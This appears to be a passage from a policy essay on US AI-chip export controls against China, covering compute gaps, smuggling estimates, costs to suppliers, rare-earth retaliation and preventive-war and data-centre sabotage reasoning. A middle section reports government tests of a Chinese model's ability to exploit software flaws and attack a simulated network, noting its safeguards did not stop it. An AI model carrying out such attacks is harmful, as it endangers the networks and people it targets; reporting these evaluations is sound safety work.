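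Even a poor check on buyers can be better than refusing everyone. Suppose 1,000 Chinese companies apply for chips and 50 of them are fronts for the army. A check catches 40 of the fronts but also turns away 95 of the 950 honest companies. A complete ban would stop the other 10 fronts but would also refuse 855 more honest companies. The ban is worth it if one front with chips would cause more than about 86 times as much harm as refusing one honest buyer. If the check caught only 25 fronts, that threshold would fall to about 34. A country-wide ban therefore makes sense when a front with chips would do very great harm or the checks are very bad, and officials who favour a ban should say which they think is true.

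### How unusual military-civil fusion is

Triolo calls military-civil fusion a vague and diffuse policy and says all armed forces draw on civilian technology. Kot's evidence supports him. The Pentagon uses its Defense Innovation Unit to bring commercial technology into its forces, and according to research Kot cites, the American system is larger and more mature than China's. Chinese strategists studied the American system closely when they designed their own. American AI companies also work openly with the US military, while Triolo sees no evidence that DeepSeek directly supports the Chinese government.

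If every army uses civilian technology, military-civil fusion does not prove that China has unusual ambitions. This weakens the case for denial much less, because the PLA would still be using civilian technology. The United States tolerates the same practice in its allies because it does not expect to fight them. But then the argument for denial rests on the expectation of war and has little to do with fusion in particular, and Beijing could use the same argument to justify withholding goods from American civilians.

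The Chinese state's power over companies may be more distinctive. The state holds a "golden share", which carries special rights, and a board seat in one of ByteDance's Chinese subsidiaries. A company that did not want to work with the PLA might find it hard to refuse. Kot warns that a simple scale from free markets to state control is crude, because governments everywhere steer business. Kot adds that a state that controls lending can influence a company without giving it orders.

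Technology can also reach the army without pressure or a contract. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a PLA institute can download them like anyone else. The second claim is therefore true of open models, though not because of military-civil fusion. Even a genuine civilian record does not show that a company's work will stay civilian.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Triolo argues that Chinese companies with military ties would never process sensitive data on foreign cloud services, because no government would allow it. If he is right, renting chips outside China is a sign that the work is civilian. The sign is imperfect, since an institute with military ties could train a model on public satellite images abroad and add its secret data at home.

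### What Chinese civilians have lost

Most of the evidence about the civilian burden comes from technology companies. Wang Qi, the Tencent vice-president whom Allen cites on the chip shortage, also said in May 2025 that tighter US controls would "widen the gap" between China and the United States in the short term. Allen added in brackets that this meant a gap in AI adoption. Wang's statement was a forecast from an executive whose company wanted more chips. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that bans on advanced chips were. But DeepSeek is unlike most civilian users because, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for all its work.

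Allen's figure of two to four times the compute also comes from an interview with Liang. Allen attributes the extra compute to weaker Nvidia chips, but in MR Online's translation of what appears to be the same interview, Liang gave a different explanation. He estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice the compute because of shortcomings in their structure and training, and that this doubled again, to four times, because they learned less from the same data. He did not mention chips in that passage. A shortage of chips might still have contributed, because developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments to improve their methods, but the figure can't be used to measure how much harm the controls did.

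Even if the fourfold penalty is real, it would affect users very differently. Needing four times as much computing raises a project's total cost by 30 percent if computing was originally 10 percent of that cost, but more than triples the total if it was 70 percent. A hospital adapting an existing model is probably closer to the first case and a frontier developer to the second, although neither can buy more computing if no chips are for sale.

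Some predictions of harm were clearly too gloomy. One analyst said in 2022 that Chinese companies were "basically going back to the Stone Age", yet by early 2025 DeepSeek had released models that could rival leading American ones. Triolo believes the controls look mostly designed to slow the economy of China, which plans to use AI almost everywhere by 2030, but he also thinks Chinese companies can get good enough results by using more of the weaker chips. Both views could be right, but the better the workarounds are, the less civilian harm there is to condemn.

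The Chinese government still describes the harm as severe. Its Commerce Ministry did so in June 2026, when the US government moved to close gaps in the chip rules, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026), but it was referring to the rights and interests of Chinese companies. None of this evidence measures the effects on patients, pupils or small businesses, so the burden on them could be large or close to nothing.

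### A hospital and a cyber unit

The third claim, that the military loss would be far larger, is easier to judge with two example users. Suppose software that reads scans would catch one more cancer early each week in each of 1,000 Chinese hospitals. If a restriction delayed the software by six months, about 26,000 patients would be diagnosed later, and changing the policy afterward would not undo those delays.

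Suppose the same restriction delays a Chinese cyber unit that wants to use a frontier model to find flaws in the software of American power grids. If the grids' operators used the six months to repair the worst flaws, the delay would prevent an attack, but if they did nothing, it would only postpone one. A long power cut would also kill patients in American hospitals, so both sides of the comparison include harm to civilians.

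Most people would probably accept the harm to the Chinese hospitals if the attack were likely, even if the restriction delayed both projects equally. But the delays would rarely be equal. Software for reading scans needs fairly few chips to train and can run on old ones, so a restriction on the best chips might hardly affect it. A cyber unit that needed a new frontier model would be delayed much more, because it would have to wait until some Chinese laboratory could train one.

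The restriction could instead make hospitals wait longer without delaying the attack. If an open model that the unit can already download is good enough, the unit needs only enough chips to run it, and the state can give the unit those chips first. The restriction would then do nothing to prevent the large military loss in the third claim.

Officials could avoid harming hospitals by quickly approving small chip orders. The same chips can run military AI, so a dishonest hospital could pass them on, but a few dozen would add little to a frontier training run. They would be more useful to a military unit that only wanted to run a trained model, so officials would have to inspect the hospital or accept that some chips would be diverted.

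### When each side would call the harm proportionate

Defenders of the controls would call the civilian harm proportionate if the technology could plausibly lead to a capability that would shift the military balance, the restriction would slow the rival's progress towards that capability, and no narrower rule would work nearly as well. They would not require proof that a particular buyer serves the PLA. By the same standard, they should drop a restriction if the capability turns out to be incremental, or if the PLA gets its chips anyway and only civilians go without.

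Triolo would keep some export controls, so he disagrees with their defenders more about the conditions than the principle. He complains that the US government did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rule and that its former officials still cannot say what the gain was. He wants officials to name the military benefit, estimate the costs and raise the limits as chips age. He also objects that American policymakers almost never acknowledge how AI could help Chinese healthcare or climate research. The 2018 Act requires them to consider the effect on the American economy, but not harm to Chinese civilians such as delayed diagnoses.

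Beijing is unlikely to call any country-wide American restriction proportionate, since Xi asked Biden to lift unilateral sanctions. But China's own export rules also treat some countries and end users differently from others, so it accepts that a state may withhold dual-use goods for its security. Beijing would find it harder to object in principle if the United States refused to supply a cyber unit than if it refused to supply every hospital in China.

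Defenders and critics of export controls could both support a rule that stopped the rival from building very large training clusters but let its hospitals buy what they needed. They would disagree about a rule that slowed both hospitals and cyber units if nobody knew which it slowed more. A defender would keep the rule because the government may not be able to undo a mistaken sale. A critic would first want evidence of a military benefit, because patients would lose time even if there were none.

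## What the restrictions have achieved and what they have cost

Measuring what the restrictions have achieved would require comparing China as it is with how it would have developed if it could have bought any chip it wanted. Nobody can observe that alternative, and most studies describe only China as it is, by counting chips, testing models or tracing shipments. They can show that China is behind, but not that the controls are the reason. The costs are slightly easier to measure, because economists can compare American companies that lost Chinese customers with similar companies that did not.

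### How much compute each country has

The research group Epoch AI estimates that American buyers have acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and that their share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026 (reported in 何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan.

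Other estimates of the American lead are similar. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The Chinese engineer Wu Hequan described a much smaller gap in September, according to Li (2026) in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. He said the United States had 46 percent of computing capacity and China had 21 percent. He seems to have counted all kinds of computing, much of which is no use for training a frontier model.

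Analysts often express compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up imports, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds, and estimates a total of about 2.7 million. A colleague of the author then estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need, and got 2.8 million. Because the colleague already knew the first figure, the match is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk considers the figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

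None of these numbers isolates the effect of the controls. American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway, and Allen cites a forecast that five US companies alone would spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026. The Washington think tank IFP comes closer by modelling a year with no chip exports to China and no smuggling. In that model, the United States gains 31 times as much compute as China. The actual ratio in early 2026 seems to have been nearer eight. Smuggling and permitted sales probably explain much of the difference, though IFP also forecasts lower chip production by Huawei than Epoch does.

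Beijing is responsible for part of the gap, because the United States would have licensed many more H200s than reached the mainland. IFP (2026) estimated that the January rule on H200s could let China buy up to one million of them, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year. Only about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

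### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute. The upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range is 6 percent. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, cited a lower estimate from IFP, 1 to 2 percent of American output, in his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

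The causes of Huawei's weakness are better evidence for the controls than the extent of that weakness. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, reportedly ordered an EUV lithography machine in April 2018, but the first Trump administration stopped it from getting one. SMIC has had to use older machines since. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, avoided this problem by using processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled.

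Those stocks are now running out. Huawei shrank each of the two dies in its new chip, the 950, from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because SMIC's process leaves more flaws and a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch's totals imply that the 910C has about 80 percent of an H100's processing performance. The 950 has less processing performance than the 910C, which it replaces, although it can work with lower-precision numbers, which suits newer models.

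Memory is an even tighter limit, as SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted in 2025. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch expects 750,000 to use a slower type of memory and about 510,000 to use foreign high-bandwidth memory from stockpiles or smugglers. Only 240,000 would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on that domestic supply alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

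Huawei is short of what the United States and its allies refuse to sell, which suggests that the controls are working as intended. It is less certain how far Huawei would have got without the controls, since only three companies outside China have mastered high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together, which uses up scarce chips faster. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The site has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States, even though China has plenty of electricity.

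### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much weaker at hacking, as might be expected of a country with a seventh of the compute. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into working attacks, with credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32 percent, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), ahead of the 24 percent scored by GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

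The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and the simulated network had no defenders. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to test what the models could do, so an ordinary customer would get less from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking. Even a 10 percent success rate could be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least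 once, unless the defenders noticed the earlier attempts.

The gap looks smaller when measured in time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December and matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking. These comparisons imply lags of about six and four months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 no model could solve any of the long hacking scenarios in one set. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and K3 has since done so too. In November, Wang put the overall American lead at six to nine months.

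A lag in months can be measured only at milestones that Chinese models have already passed. K3 had not achieved code execution, the task that matters most to an attacker, so its lag on that task is unknown. The comparisons also leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

K3 also does not show what China can do with its own chips. Grunewald reports that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing filings. Moonshot disputes this. Feith says Chinese laboratories also make large-scale use of American models' answers to train their own. The lag of four to nine months is therefore what remains after smuggling, renting and imitation. Better enforcement could have made it longer, and without controls it might have been shorter or nonexistent.

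### Whether the PLA has felt any effect

Nobody has publicly shown that the controls delayed or weakened a particular Chinese weapon or military unit. The nearest thing to a measured military effect is the lag of Chinese models behind American ones in hacking ability. It gives American defenders some months in which they could fix flaws before Chinese models can exploit them.

Institutions close to the PLA can still get small numbers of chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the defence industry. Feith cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the PLA had bought servers from the American company Super Micro, although both were on the Entity List.

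Fifty-six chips are enough for narrow military software but not for a frontier model, so any military effect of the controls is probably on work that needs thousands of chips. The lack of an observed effect is weak evidence that there is none, because the PLA keeps its best projects secret and has not fought a major war since 1979.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's compute, or about half as much as China got from legal imports and its own factories.

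Epoch first listed alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which totaled 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, 100,000 confirmed chips imply a total of 125,000, but if they detect 10 percent, the total is a million. Epoch's median guess was about 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion.

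For the second method, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips, which gives a range from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. Epoch's totals are close to earlier ones from CNAS and ChinaTalk, but the three are not independent, because Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure.

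Almost 90 percent of the compute in Epoch's list comes from two disputed cases. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro over an alleged scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth reaching China, though other passages suggest at least half of the chips did. Grunewald points to power supply as further evidence, since the servers reportedly went to a Bangkok company and would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred.

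The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

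Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has a commercial reason to say so, but if it is right, Epoch's list shrinks by about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Even a chip counted in a warehouse could still be on its way to China. Huang resigned in November 2026 during an investigation into his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and was back in his job by early December.

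### SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts

The largest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. On 12 November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They took the figure from the firm's Accelerator Model, a subscription database. The next day, Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted that to as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt per chip. A recent chip can need closer to two kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, which would lower the count to about 750,000.

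Nanos, Patel and Sherman published some of the supporting evidence on 4 December in *No Red Flags* (2026). China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. Legal trade could account for part of this gap, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a server shipped legally through Malaysia would add to it. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary ones.

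Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If a server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips, less than a third of even the lower figure of 750,000. The rest may have arrived in other years or by other routes, but outsiders have to rely on SemiAnalysis's claim. The total is plausible, though, because Epoch's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 amounts to about 466,000 actual chips, which would need 0.65 to 0.95 gigawatts, and smuggling continued after that.

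Trade records also support Epoch's estimate. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Importers have little reason to hide these servers from Chinese customs, since selling them is legal in China. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after reports that its B300 chips were in a state-owned company's network (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Smuggled chips are still a large part of China's supply, even if they are a small part of Nvidia's sales.

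Export controls make chips more expensive even when some are smuggled past them. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so a Chinese laboratory with a fixed budget may get only half as many.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Overseas rental is harder to count because no chip crosses China's border. By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can also legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk names remote access as one of the two largest uncertainties in its count.

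Patel and colleagues argue that rental should not count as a failure. Like Chung, they value the power to cut customers off. They add that American companies earn the profits and that the United States can watch what Chinese laboratories do. That last claim is harder to believe after the Megaspeed case, in which Nvidia had trouble even finding the chips.

### What American and allied companies have lost

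The best study of costs is a 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva. They used supply-chain records to identify American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls, and compared them with companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected in the following weeks. These suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, and $130 billion in total.

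The suppliers also became less profitable, borrowed less from banks and employed fewer people. They dropped some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries. Because the study has a comparison group, we can attribute these losses to the controls with some confidence. But it covers controls on Chinese companies in general, many of which had nothing to do with AI. A fall in share prices also reflects what investors feared. Nvidia, the supplier with the most to lose from the chip limits, became several times more valuable over the following years because demand elsewhere grew fast.

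When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. These sums were large even for Nvidia, which had revenue of $44 billion in the quarter of the charge. AMD took a charge of about $800 million for its own China chip. The ban achieved little, because the administration reversed it within months and, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of better chips into China while it lasted.

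The controls have cost makers of chipmaking equipment less than many expected. Allen says the controls changed what China bought and moved some demand for advanced machines to other countries, but probably did not change the overall growth in demand. Chinese companies bought large numbers of older machines instead. Feith complains that some American companies sell to China from factories abroad, and that Dutch and Japanese suppliers undercut the American companies that cannot. The cost to the industry has therefore been modest partly because China can still buy a lot of equipment.

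### China's retaliation with rare earths

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in cars, drones and missiles. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and several European car-parts suppliers stopped production lines.

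On 9 October Beijing announced much wider controls, adding five more rare earths and requiring licences for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The rule on foreign-made goods was nearly a copy of the American foreign direct product rule. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the October measures for a year from 10 November 2025. The April licensing requirements stayed in force, although Beijing agreed to make licences easier to get.

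Not all of this can be attributed to the chip controls. The April licences came two days after Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, and Beijing would probably have responded to those even without the chip controls. The October measures came ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates, so their link to export controls is closer. The clearest case is from 3 December 2024, when China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. A few weeks earlier, the US Geological Survey had estimated that losing gallium and germanium could reduce American output by $3.4 billion.

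China's retaliation also led the United States to lift its limits on chip-design software and suspend the affiliates rule in exchange for minerals. If China can repeat this, every future restriction will be harder to keep.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese technology

*Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) argues that Washington has taught Beijing not to buy American AI. After more than three years of restrictions, Beijing blocks the chips that Washington is willing to sell, Huawei's replacements are in mass production, and a leading Chinese laboratory launches its models on Chinese chips. These developments might have happened without the controls.

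Allen accepts that the controls made China want its own chips more. After the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, Beijing told local governments to do everything they could for the chip industry. But he doubts that this led to faster progress. He cites a 2024 Bernstein Research review of China's goals for different parts of the industry, and concludes that technical and market complexity predicted progress better than export controls did. The comparison is useful, but it can't fully separate the two explanations because the United States aimed its controls at the most difficult technologies.

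Huawei's own history is stronger evidence of the controls' effect. In 2018 it launched an advanced phone chip a few weeks after Apple launched an equivalent, and in 2019 it launched an AI chip made with a generation of manufacturing technology that Nvidia adopted a year later. TSMC made both Huawei chips. Then the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, and by 2026 Huawei's newest AI chip had half the performance of a four-year-old Nvidia chip. That decline is hard to explain without the controls.

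Allen goes further in his best-known counterfactual, where he says it is possible, perhaps likely, that without the chip controls the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been in China. China could have supplied the electricity and built quickly. But at Allen's prices the chips alone would cost $25 billion to $60 billion, and Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese spenders, said in February 2025 that it would invest about $53 billion in cloud computing and AI over three years. American companies could afford several such clusters, and they were competing for the same limited supply from TSMC. A Chinese lead therefore seems possible, but calling it likely is too strong unless the Chinese state had paid. It is much safer to say that Chinese companies would have had considerably more compute without the controls, since they wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get.

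The argument about efficient models has the same difficulty. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts. Scarcity clearly shaped some of DeepSeek's work, since its engineers reorganised training to suit chips with slow links. But every developer wants cheaper models, and American developers with plenty of chips have also cut their costs. It is plausible that scarcity also encourages Chinese companies to publish their weights, because customers can then run the models on their own chips, but nobody has tested this.

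Separating controls on equipment from controls on finished chips makes the dispute easier to settle. Denying China EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory almost certainly slowed its chipmaking. Denying it Nvidia's chips gave Huawei customers, but Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, and memory limits how many it can make. The extra customers therefore mainly help Huawei fund future factories rather than increase China's supply of chips now. Any acceleration in China's chipmaking would come mostly towards 2030, when Epoch expects memory to be less of a constraint.

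### Best estimates and how far to trust them

| Effect | Best estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in compute | Seven to nine times China's | High that it is large, medium on the figure |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | Under 4 percent of Nvidia's compute | High |
| Lag of Chinese models | Four to nine months, unknown for the hardest hacking tasks | Medium |
| Share of these gaps due to the controls | Probably a large part of the chip gap, unknown for models | Medium for chips, low for models |
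| Effect on Chinese forces | None observed; perhaps some months' delay in hacking | Very low |
| Smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million | High that it is substantial, low on the figure |
| Restricted chips in China by late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, according to SemiAnalysis | Low |
| Smuggled and rented chips together | Almost half of China's compute | Low |
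| Loss to American suppliers | $130 billion in market value, for controls of all kinds | Medium |
| Nvidia's loss on the H20 in 2025 | A $4.5 billion charge and about $10.5 billion in sales over two quarters | High |
| Rare-earth retaliation | Short factory closures and the loss of some US controls | High that it happened, low on how much the chip controls caused |
| Chinese substitution | Slower chipmaking so far, with more money for domestic chips later | Medium on the first part, low on the second |

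## How the rival may respond if the advantage looks decisive

A rival can also follow Chhabra's principle of taking more risk when the stakes are higher. If Beijing believed the United States would soon have a decisive advantage, it would have good reason to take large risks to get the same capability or to stop the Americans from finishing theirs. Beijing responded to earlier controls by restricting minerals, but it might respond to the prospect of American dominance by sabotaging data centres or attacking Taiwan.

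This danger reduces the expected net gain from a restriction. In the earlier high-stakes example, the broad restriction had an expected net gain of 51.2. That gain would disappear if the restriction made a war with a loss of 1,000 about five percentage points more likely. Higher stakes therefore don't necessarily strengthen the case for restriction, because they make denial more valuable but also make the rival more desperate.

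### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state arms in response, and both may end up in more danger than before. The problem is worst when neither can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

Chinese officials find it hard to judge what an American data centre is for, just as American officials find it hard to judge the purpose of a Chinese order for chips. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win. One may also not know that the other has already broken into its networks.

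American politicians have not made their intentions sound defensive. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work as well as the best people. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese military planner has to consider that American leaders mean this, even though Americans may hear it as ordinary boasting, and that the chip controls are part of the same plan.

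Economic restrictions can also lead to war, even without a new weapon. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes a powerful state that fears a weaker one's growth and limits its access to resources or markets. If the limits do enough damage, the weaker state may fight. The chip controls alone look much too mild to cause a war this way, since China can still trade in most other things.

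### Powell's account of preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why states fight wars of any kind, since fighting destroys things and there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer. He thinks a common scholarly explanation, that states misjudge each other's strength or resolve, fits some cases badly. In 1939, for example, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

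He argues that states can also fight because they cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose the United States and China are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as influence in the western Pacific. A war would permanently destroy 20 percent of it, and the winner would take the rest. Each now has a 50 percent chance of winning, but next year AI will raise the American chance to 90 percent. If China fights now, it can expect:

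0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year

If China waits, the United States will be able to expect 0.72 a year from a war (0.9 × 0.8) and will accept no less in a settlement. That leaves China with at most:

1 − 0.72 = 0.28 a year

China does better by fighting now. Each side can expect 0.40 from war and would get 0.50 from an equal split, but China has no reason to trust an American promise to keep to that split. Once the United States is stronger, it can threaten war and demand 0.72, leaving China with 0.28.

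For states that care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war is:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning, and d is the share of the value that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If AI raised the American chance only to 60 percent, the left side would be 0.08, so China would wait. A slow shift is also less dangerous than a fast one, because the United States can offer China good terms for several years before China's position worsens.

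If the two sides are evenly matched now, the shift cannot exceed 50 percentage points, so under this condition a war that destroyed more than a third of the value would never be worth starting. A nuclear war would surely destroy more than that. But d is the share that the leaders making the decision think would be lost, and rulers who expected the Americans to overthrow them might care less about the damage than their people would. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance much smaller than a decisive advantage.

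The model also assumes that China can see the shift coming. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by Debs and Monteiro on what happens when a state chooses to build up its power. If the rival can see the whole build-up, it can threaten to attack before the build-up takes effect, so the first state won't begin one. War therefore requires some uncertainty about what the first state is doing. Frontier AI creates plenty of uncertainty because companies keep their best models private.

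### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, apply similar reasoning to AI. They expect a state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence to sabotage the project, perhaps first by hacking a training run and eventually by firing missiles at data centres. If both sides know this, neither should try for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

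*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in Time, presents a hypothetical in which China is in the lead and about to build AI that improves itself. It is hard to believe Washington would simply wait.

Sabotage can be tempting even when war is not. Suppose a war would destroy 60 percent of the value, so that China would never start one on purpose. In Powell's model, China can then keep as much as 0.80 a year while the two sides are evenly matched, and 0.64 once the American chance of winning reaches 90 percent. A war now would leave it with 0.20. If sabotage has an even chance of preventing the shift, China can expect 0.72, provided that the United States does not respond with war. Sabotage is worth trying as long as the chance of such a war is below about 15 percent:

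(0.72 − 0.64) / (0.72 − 0.20) ≈ 0.15

These numbers are invented, but they show why a rational government might run a risk of nuclear war that most people would consider insane.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that satellites and spies can find chips and data centres much more easily than a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though US intelligence agencies follow Chinese AI closely. A government could also raise a false alarm, for instance by concluding that a rival is pursuing superintelligence when it is buying chips for a national cloud service. Spying on a project to measure its progress also looks much like spying to copy it.

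It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a developer can get a little closer to superintelligence every month without taking any one alarming step. A defender of the original paper replied under their article that thousands of AIs doing AI research by themselves would be an obvious threshold, and would take months to reach their goal. That reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because METR estimates that AI already accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, and people could keep handing over a little more of the work each month without the research becoming automatic on any particular day.

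Delaney instead argues that Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. China could also show the Americans roughly where the line was by starting with small cyberattacks. This works only if the Americans can tell who attacked them, and Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make that harder.

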